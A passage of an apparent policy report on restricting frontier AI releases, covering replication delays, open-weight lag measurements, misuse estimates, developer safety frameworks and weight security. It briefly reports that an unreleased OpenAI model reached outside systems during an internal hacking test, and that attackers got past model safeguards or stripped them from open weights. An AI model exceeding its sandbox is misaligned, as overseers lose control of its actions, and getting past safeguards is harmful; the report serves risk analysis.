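| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Weights, until launch | Advance news | A reported leak, then the planned release | Leak came 1 day early | None known |
| o1 (2024) | Weights, method, full reasoning | Test scores, hosted model | DeepSeek released R1 | 4 months | One group's plan to automate phishing with DeepSeek |
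| Mythos Preview (2026) | Weights, general access | Test results, access for partners | Rivals released similar models | Under 1 month (closed), 5–7 months (open-weight) | Attacks rose in October, but the attackers' models are unknown |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Weights | Test scores, access for partners | Z.ai released them as planned | 2 weeks | The same October attacks |

Each delay starts at the model's announcement or launch, except for Miqu, which Mistral never announced. Miqu's delay starts at the end of its main training.

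The table shows no clear relationship between how long a restriction lasted and the misuse that followed. GPT-3 and Miqu have almost the same entry in the last column, although one restriction lasted about six times as long as the other. Known misuse depends on what a model can do and on who looks for it, so these cases can't show how much harm a longer delay prevents.

### What made a delay short or long

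The cost of the work left to outsiders explains much of the difference in how long they took to rebuild these models. XavierXiao's version of DreamBooth trained in 15 minutes on two graphics cards and appeared after 11 days. The GPT-2 replica needed about $50,000 of computing and took six months. Meta spent about $6 million on computing for OPT-175B, by Cottier's estimate, and took 23 months. The cost rose at least a hundredfold from each case to the next, while the delay rose about 16-fold and then fourfold. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a model must be far more expensive to copy for a restriction to last much longer.

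A published recipe shortens the delay only if the recipe was the hard part. It was for DreamBooth, because Stable Diffusion and most of the necessary code were already public. GPT-3's published settings saved an imitator perhaps 8% of the computation. OpenAI published no recipe for o1, but DeepSeek already had a strong base model and needed only four months. Keeping a method secret therefore gives a developer little protection once others have a good model to apply their own methods to.

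LLaMA leaked within a week while Miqu took months, probably because more people had access to LLaMA. But NovelAI's model leaked in three days even though the company had not shared it with anyone outside.

Someone must also want to build an equivalent and be willing to release it. Several groups held back their copies of GPT-2, and companies that could afford to build a model like GPT-3 had not realized how useful it would be.

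Hacking ability is harder to restrict in this way because it overlaps with the programming skill that companies want to sell. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and other work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Axios reported that Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. A capability with few buyers might stay scarce for longer, but none of the ten cases tests this.

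### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A developer that restricts a leading model in late 2026 should expect an open-weight equivalent within about four to seven months, according to most current measurements.

Researchers usually measure the lag by matching scores. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date $D$ with a score of $S$, and a closed model first reached that score on date $T(S)$. The lag is then

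$$D-T(S).$$

In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this formula to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large, because a new closed model can greatly widen that difference in one day, while the lag grows by only a day.

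Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. As *How far do open weights trail the frontier* explains, the index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version of this method, a model with ability $C$ solves a task of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-d)}},$$

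where $a$ sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together makes it possible to compare models that took different tests.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. By May 2026, it had raised the estimate to four months and 8 points for models released in 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. The same gap can therefore correspond to four months or seven, probably because closed models improve in jumps.

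Estimates for a single model are much less certain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But its uncertainty range, from 148.4 to 159.3, also includes GPT-5.5's score, and that closed model came out three days after Kimi K2.6.

The lag in a dangerous skill matters more for misuse than the average lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index made up of hacking tests. In July, AISI gave models five attempts at each of its short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched a closed model about four months older. On simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it had only a few networks to test on. AISI says its newest tests, with Kimi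 K3.1 Pro, suggest that the gap has "broadly held".

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2's hacking ability but found the model further behind in general ability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* instead rates each model by the length of the hacking tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how many hours those tasks take human experts.

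The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag of open-weight models at less than a year. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition repeated an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year, and attributes the estimate to Somala and Emberson. Their study, as listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, covered models small enough to run on a home graphics card, so the lag for the largest open-weight models would be shorter.

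| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
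| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Hacking ability of GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| 2026 safety report, according to Zhang | Probably models for home computers | 6–12 months |

The choice of benchmark explains some of the differences. *How far behind are open models* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private benchmarks probably give the better estimate. If so, some of the shorter lags in the table understate how far behind open-weight models are.

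A model can also do well on general benchmarks but badly in one field, as Kimi K3 did in hacking. This may be because its developer trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That explanation depends on a US government adviser's accusation of distillation.

The testers' budget also affects the measured lag. When researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex more tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Recent models have doubled their time horizons about every 5.7 months, so the larger budget had about the same effect as ten months of progress. A lag of a few months could easily result from testing the two models under different settings.

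Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use benchmarks from each, rather than measuring a single continuous trend, because each benchmark stops being useful once most models do well on it. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. For early scaling, for example, they compared Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The time halved from one era to the next.

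This measures how fast a breakthrough spreads, which is close to what a developer with a new capability needs to know. But three eras give only two halvings, and dating the eras differently might change the result. The cases in this reference fit the general decline, from about two years for GPT-3 to four months for o1, but it hasn't been smooth, since Mythos Preview took five to seven months.

### The falling price of a given ability

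An open-weight equivalent is of little use to someone who can't afford to run it, but this cost is falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year.

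Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The price of a given score usually falls fastest soon after a model first reaches that score, by 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

If the price of AI use falls 13-fold per year, an attack that needs $10,000 of it today would cost about $770 after one year and $60 after two. This matters most to small-time criminals, since a government can pay the original price. A restriction may protect people from poorer attackers somewhat longer than the table of cases suggests, because those attackers also have to wait for the price to fall.

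They may not have to wait long, though, because open-weight equivalents often start out cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

The 13-fold figure is for tests, and attacks involve other costs. One reader of the article pointed out that people also pay for retries, supporting software and human checks, which probably get cheaper more slowly. Another noted that AI companies lose money, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the annual decline that range from about threefold on one mathematics exam to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

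The cheapest model in the GPQA example was GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI controls. A lower price makes misuse cheaper, but the developer loses control only if the model is also open-weight.

### A simple estimate of misuse prevented

The misuse that a restriction prevents depends on how much it lowers the rate of misuse and on how long it lasts:

$$\text{misuse prevented} = (m_{\text{open}}-m_{\text{restricted}})\times\text{delay}$$

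Here $m_{\text{open}}$ is the number of incidents per month if anyone can download the model, and $m_{\text{restricted}}$ is the number while the restriction holds.

Suppose a model would be misused 100 times per month if released openly and 20 times per month while restricted, so restriction prevents 80 incidents per month. Both rates are invented, because nobody has measured either one for any model in this reference. At these rates, an 11-day restriction like DreamBooth's would prevent about 29 incidents, and a 23-month restriction like GPT-3's would prevent 1,840. In reality, an image method and a language model would not have the same rates.

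People need time to learn how to misuse a new model, so incidents would probably build up gradually. This changes the estimate less than one might expect. Few incidents would occur in the first 11 days of an open release, but an 11-day restriction would also delay the later, busier months by 11 days.

A leak can end the restriction early. If a leak has the same chance of happening at any time, with a rate of $h$ per month, a restriction planned for $D$ months lasts on average

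$$\frac{1-e^{-hD}}{h}$$

months. With an invented leak rate of 0.1 per month, the results are:

| Planned delay | Incidents prevented without a leak | Expected delay with the leak risk | Incidents prevented with the leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 29 | Almost 11 days | 28 |
| 12 months | 960 | 7.0 months | 559 |
| 23 months | 1,840 | 9.0 months | 720 |

The leak risk hardly affects the short restriction but removes more than half the benefit of the longest one. At this leak rate, no restriction can last more than ten months on average, however long the developer plans it to be. Halving the leak rate would make a planned 12-month restriction last about two months longer on average, the same gain as extending the plan to 23 months.

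The formula leaves out any work defenders do during the delay that still helps afterwards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If repairing them prevented ten incidents per month for a year after an equivalent model appeared, that would add 120 to the total. An 11-day restriction would leave almost no time for such repairs.

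Restriction can also cause incidents, for example when a defender can't use the model to find a flaw before an attacker does. Those incidents count toward $m_{\text{restricted}}$. If there were enough of them, the restriction would do more harm than good, and a longer delay would increase the net harm.

### Why failed restrictions are easier to notice

A leak makes news on a particular day. A successful restriction rarely does, so a list of well-known cases probably contains too many failures.

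For example, imagine 100 restrictions, of which 20 fail. If people hear about 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will know of 18 failures and eight successes. About 69% of the restrictions they know of will have failed, compared with 20% of all restrictions. These numbers are also invented, but the known cases do lean toward failures. Both of Seger and colleagues' examples were failures, while DeepMind's unreleased Gopher gets much less attention.

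Secret theft has the opposite effect, because it makes a failed restriction look like a success.

The measured delays have a similar problem, because researchers can measure only what people publish. A company may have matched o1 or Mythos Preview without telling anyone. In that case, the restriction would have ended earlier than the table suggests for people inside that company, but not for the general public.

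### When a substitute counts as equivalent

The length of a delay also depends on how good a substitute the attacker needs. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 is therefore a poor substitute for an attacker who needs to complete the whole attack, but it may be good enough for one who only wants something that can be stolen halfway through.

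The same problem affects the five-month figure for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. But Barry found that GLM-5.3's scores matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so this puts it at about the level of the best closed models in February, two months before Mythos Preview. By that measure, the first open-weight equivalent was probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, and the delay was about seven months.

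Both findings can be true, because a combined index and a test of exploit-building measure different things. The shorter delay is the more relevant one for anyone worried about finished exploits.

In some fields, open-weight models may be almost as capable as closed ones. Zhang describes an OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Restricting a closed model because of that skill would have prevented little misuse in August 2025, although closed models may still have been better at other parts of making a weapon.

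### Misuse of hosted models

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent all misuse. OpenAI's threat reports from 2025 and 2026, described in the section on LLaMA, include influence operations and a phishing project that relied on ChatGPT. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed a large espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to break complex attacks into smaller steps. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Claude automated 80–90% of the operations. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites this campaign and an earlier Anthropic report on "vibe hacking" as examples of people managing AI agents through the stages of a break-in.

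Safeguards stop some of these people. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, but an attacker can keep trying until the developer closes the account.

Safeguards also vary widely between models. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic ran these tests on a competitor's model, so an independent repetition would be more convincing. But anyone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computer can remove its safeguards anyway.

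In the formula, restriction prevents fewer incidents when more misuse happens through hosted models. In the earlier example, 20 incidents per month still happened under restriction. If that number were 60, restriction would prevent 40 incidents per month instead of 80, and the 23-month delay would prevent 920 instead of 1,840.

Counting published incidents is not a reliable way to estimate these rates, because developers can see misuse only on their own services. Hosted models could therefore have far more documented misuse than open-weight models even if criminals used both equally.

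## What the cases imply for release decisions

Developers can use the cases to estimate roughly how long a restriction might last, but not to determine whether the delay does more good than harm. Researchers disagree about that, and especially about how much evidence of danger a developer needs before withholding a model.

### Waiting for evidence of added risk

Kapoor and colleagues think claims about the danger of open-weight models should rest on marginal risk, which they assess in six steps. One of their examples is automated search for software flaws. They wrote in February 2024, so the table's last column adds what had changed by late 2026.

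| Step | Answer in February 2024 | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states search for flaws automatically | Models can also write working exploits |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have search tools and need only one flaw | Cheap models can also recognise many flaws |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws | Companies have also used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software |
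| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open-weight models | GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, but nobody knows which models the autumn's attackers used |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend themselves | Defenders can use models too, and know their own systems better | Mozilla kept up, but many volunteers did not |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Anyone can download a model with advanced hacking skills |

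Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low, which was reasonable in 2024. Their sixth step was especially useful because in it they identified which assumption to watch. Project Glasswing was an attempt to keep that assumption true for a few more months.

The method doesn't always support open release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images of real people and found that open-weight image models add considerable risk, because anyone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person and many run on a phone or laptop.

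The six steps can't settle a release decision alone, because they leave out the benefits of release and the drawbacks of withholding a model. They also can't cover a threat that nobody has thought of.

### Restricting before the evidence arrives

In their paper on open-sourcing, Seger and colleagues recommend more caution with the most capable models. They expect some future models to help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and they think developers should not publish those models' weights, at least at first.

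Publishing ordinary software has usually done more good than harm, partly because outsiders find and repair its flaws. But an attacker who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and train it to do new things. Correcting a model's flaws is also slow and difficult, and nobody can make users install the corrected version, which anyone exploiting a flaw has good reason to avoid.

This position takes leaks into account. Suppose that publishing a model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and that a restricted model has a 25% chance of leaking. Even if a leak is as dangerous as an open release, restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that restricting a model can be worthwhile even if it might leak. Restriction achieves little only if a leak is nearly certain, as it was with LLaMA.

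The 2% figure is the weak point. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of hacking. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show how much of that danger comes from open-weight models.

The amount of evidence needed to justify restricting a model's release should depend on how bad the worst outcome would be. Many people expected LLaMA to cause a flood of spam and fake news, and there was little harm in waiting to see whether it did. But waiting for evidence that a model can help someone start an epidemic could lead to a great many deaths.

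### Sharing part of a model, or sharing it later

A developer can offer structured access to a model instead of publishing everything or nothing. Shevlane defends this approach because it lets people benefit from a model without receiving the means to copy it. The developer can control what people use the model for and, separately, whether they can alter or reproduce it. But structured access also gives the developer a lot of power over who may use the model and for what.

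In 2019, Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone proposed a graded approach to releasing research that could help people make fake images, audio or video. They treated what to release, when to release it and who receives it as separate decisions. For example, researchers might publish a paper at once, share the code with a few colleagues, and wait to publish the trained model until someone has built a tool to detect its output.

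If a developer withholds a model so that others can repair their software, it makes sense to release the model once they have done so, rather than after an arbitrary 90 days. But the developer also needs a latest release date, since some repairs may never come and a competitor may publish an equivalent model first.

### When "someone else will release it anyway" is a good argument

Developers often justify a release by saying that somebody else would soon publish a similar model. This is a good argument if the other model would be about as capable, reach the same people, and come out soon whatever the first developer did. OpenAI could fairly have made this argument about the full GPT-2 in November 2019, when a replica and larger models were already public.

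People who predict that someone else will publish a comparable model often don't say how soon. In May 2020, it would have been correct to say that someone would eventually publish a model as good as GPT-3, but it took about two years or more. Comparable open-weight models followed Mythos Preview within five to seven months, but Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox by then.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a post from February 2026, points out that a company's filters, monitoring and account checks protect only its own models. If open-weight models reach the same level 6 to 12 months later, people can misuse those instead. This is a good reason to prepare for open-weight models catching up, but it doesn't show that the delay is worthless.

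People can also easily overestimate how similar two models are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) contrasts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's updated R1. Anthropic kept Opus 4 closed and warned that it might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined benchmark in July 2025. But Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark doesn't closely match Anthropic's tests for weapons risk, so R1's release didn't show that restricting Opus 4 was pointless.

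The argument that restraint is useless because others will publish anyway can become self-fulfilling. Suppose five other developers each have an independent 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model within a year. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If each decides that its own restraint is probably useless and becomes three times as likely to publish, that chance rises to 83%, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

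Restraint can also hold for a while, as it did among the groups that kept their copies of GPT-2 private.

### How a rising baseline hides the total risk

Small increases in risk also compound from one release to the next. Suppose each new model raises the risk of some harm by 5% compared with the models already available, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After $k$ releases, the risk is

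$$R_k=R_0\times1.05^k,$$

where $R_0$ is the original risk. It almost doubles after 14 releases, although every developer has kept to the 5% limit.

Comparing each new model with those available at a fixed date prevents competitors' later releases from making it look safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to define models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of rare experts whom it would otherwise have to recruit. The policy gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise".

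A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it doesn't show what one more release would change. Developers need to use both the older baseline, to see how dangerous the overall situation has become, and the current one, to see how much of that danger they can still prevent.

### What the leading developers promise about competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules for releasing dangerous models, and each leaves room to respond to what competitors do.

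OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI says it may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

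OpenAI's promise to announce any change to its safeguards is useful because it lets outsiders object. The check on overall risk is weaker, because once a competitor has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little risk. OpenAI could therefore relax its safeguards considerably and still pass the check.

These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A search in early December found no published replacement for the 2025 framework.

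In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described Astra, the company's first model to reach the Critical level in hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The weights of GLM-5.3 became public at about the same time, but OpenAI still said Astra needed stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures alone.

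Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to justify a release by pointing to the risks of competitors' models. The company must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that from other models, is small. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

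Anthropic also promises to delay a model that can automate AI research until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It may rarely have that evidence, since developers keep much of their work secret and are often only months apart.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, favors honesty about these limits over promises that a company would not keep. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would create more of the less careful competitors that Anthropic feared.

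Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards protect society much less if only one developer adopts them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

### Whether to publish the method

Before publishing a method, a developer can ask what a competent outsider would still lack after reading the paper. Withholding the code is hardly worthwhile if all that remains is a little programming, as with DreamBooth. Publishing the paper gives away much less if the outsider would still need millions of dollars' worth of computing, as with GPT-3.

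The hardest case is a cheap method that could make an existing open-weight model dangerous. Withholding only the code would achieve little, so the developer would have to withhold the paper, or at least its most important details. It could first share the withheld material with people who might develop a defence. Another team may find the same method in the meantime, so delaying publication only makes sense if those people can make useful progress quickly.

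Publicity alone can encourage imitators, as it did with GPT-3. But a developer that says nothing can't warn the public, and outsiders can't question its decisions.

### How many copies to hand out

The formula for leaks in the section on LLaMA can also give a limit on the number of recipients. If each person has a chance $p$ of leaking the weights, and the developer will accept a total chance of at most $P$, the number of people $n$ must satisfy

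$$n\leq\frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, a developer that accepts at most a 5% chance of any leak can give them to 51 people. If careful selection lowers each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the developer can include 512. It must count individuals rather than organisations, because one employee was enough to leak Miqu.

Özcan and colleagues suggest letting qualified researchers download some high-risk models through verified-access programmes, like those that UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American genetic database, use for medical data. Everyone else could experiment with the models in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps users from downloading the weights.

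The comparison with medical data is useful, but it somewhat understates the risk of a leak. Few researchers would gain anything by posting patients' genetic data online, whereas many people wanted LLaMA and some thought it wrong to withhold it. A verified-access programme for a popular model would therefore need fewer recipients or stricter checks than one for medical data.

### How to prepare for a leak

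A developer should know what its model can do without safeguards before it shares the first copy, because anyone with the leaked weights can remove the safeguards. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai recommend simulating such attacks before an open release by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks and measuring the result. The same test would help a developer that plans to keep its weights private, since they might leak.

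OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss-120b in the biology test described earlier. It published the weights even though, according to Zhang, it had concluded that the release might add some biological risk.

Some protection can remain after a model's weights are released or leaked. Concordia AI and Z.ai consider removing dangerous material from the training data one of the most durable defences, since fine-tuning can't reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. Methods for removing knowledge from a trained model are much weaker. In one experiment, researchers undid them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering the training data has limits too, because a user can supply the missing information in a prompt. It would probably also be hard to apply to hacking, where much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

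Preventing theft is a separate task from deciding whether to release a model. RAND's report on model weights describes five security levels and which attackers a developer can probably keep out at each.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
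| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's first recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. RAND also recommends setting up a programme to detect disloyal insiders and hiring testers to attack the systems. None of these measures needs a technical breakthrough, although reaching RAND's security level 5 would need further research.

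Anthropic's policy says that models able to help create new biological weapons or automate AI research will probably need roughly level 4 security, but it lists this as a recommendation for the industry, not as its own commitment. The security reviews described earlier reportedly put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or below level 3, so neither company should assume that governments don't have its weights.

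A leak plan should also specify whom the developer will warn, which hosting sites it will contact and what it will tell the public. Early warning matters more than takedown requests, which did little to contain LLaMA or NovelAI's model. A software maintainer who learns of a leak on the first day can at least make urgent repairs sooner.

### What defenders should do with the delay

VulnCheck counted about 30 repairs per month for Project Glasswing. At that rate, maintainers would repair about 150 flaws during a five-month delay and about 15 during the two weeks that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, so they need to know which flaws to repair first.

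Besides paying for repairs, a developer could give maintainers a tested fix with each report, and limit new reports to what they can handle.

The most useful safeguard against biological weapons may have little to do with AI. Concordia AI and Z.ai mention requiring companies that sell DNA to check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. Such checks would make an attack harder whichever AI model the attacker used, and even if they used none, so they would remain useful after a leak.

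It seems unwise to plan a release on the assumption that the most advanced closed models will defend against dangerous open-weight ones, since no such defence system exists yet. Some people expect one to emerge. The February 2026 post quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and thought that much more capable systems would probably discover and stop terrorists using an older open-weight model. The post argues that this would require surveillance of AI users around the world, which few leaders support and no country could impose alone.

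### What outside researchers lose

Outside researchers usually can't study a closed model's internal calculations. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies also regularly retire closed models, after which outsiders can't repeat experiments on them.

A developer's safeguards can block legitimate work too. One group of researchers used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including the toxic things they write. Most closed models would have suppressed the toxic writing.

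Researchers need a model's training data, as well as its weights, to find out whether the model picked up a bias from that data or had already seen the questions on a test. Many open-weight developers don't publish the data.

Structured access can reduce these losses if a developer gives researchers more than a chat window. The developer could keep old versions available, switch off filters for approved experiments and let researchers inspect the model's internal calculations on its own servers. This takes money and staff time, and the developer would still choose who gets access unless it left that choice to a neutral board.

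### Recent proposals

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which a developer gives more access to a model as it shows that the model is safer. Most models could stay open, while the most dangerous might never be released to the public. They want AI safety institutes to help set the thresholds, because one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They do not supply the thresholds, so a developer cannot use their proposal alone to decide how much access to give.

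Zhang's proposal addresses an earlier problem, which is that developers often test for misuse without saying exactly whose misuse they mean. Zhang describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would choose a profile before testing, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial.

The result of a safety test can depend on which potential misusers the developer considers. A model might give no useful help to a biology student working alone for a month, but a lot to five trained scientists with a laboratory and two years. A developer that tested only the student's case could report that the model was safe without saying anything false. If it had named both profiles in advance, readers would notice that one result was missing.

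But profiles can't make the tests reliable. David Krueger, a researcher quoted by Zhang, told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

Concordia AI and Z.ai offer the most detailed scheme. It places a model in one of three zones based on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after someone has altered it, and how well society could cope.

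| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Releases the model in stages, to approved users or through an API |
| Red | Suspends or postpones the release |

The scheme accounts for attackers helping one another. An unskilled person may be unable to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can remove them once and post the altered version for everyone. A developer that plans to publish the weights should therefore judge the model by what the most capable attackers could do with it.

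Concordia AI and Z.ai also recommend the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well behind. Used alone, this would be another rising baseline, since a model with dangerous hacking skills could qualify for lighter checks just because closed models had improved. The two organizations also set fixed "red lines" for particular dangers, which should prevent this, and they ask developers to review whether small risks have added up over successive releases.

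Z.ai has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight models are manageable, and it presents its staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example. But if Z.ai decided that GLM-5.3 belonged in the red zone, it could not take the weights back. The framework would then leave the response to hosting sites, software makers and others who had no say in the release.

### Keeping models inside the company

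On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause on general releases and said it would last until the company had better filters against misuse. Tying release to a safeguard rather than a date makes sense if misuse by customers is the main worry. But Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, and outsiders will find that decision hard to check.

Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

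The July break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's reply. An unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. No customer had misused the model, and nobody had leaked its weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names this incident and the early evidence about Astra as two recent signs of growing risk.

OpenAI now treats internal use of its models as a stage with its own dangers. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company keeps models in closed environments during research, then tests their behaviour and monitors them closely when employees start to use them. These measures are in addition to its protections against misuse by the public.

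Employees can also misuse a model. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends controls that would stop even the chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders would probably struggle to confirm that these controls work if they could never examine the model.

An internal-only policy would also take away the defenders' head start. Keeping Mythos Preview inside Anthropic would have stopped the online group from using it, but it would also have stopped Mozilla from using it to repair Firefox, unless Anthropic had offered to search the code for flaws.
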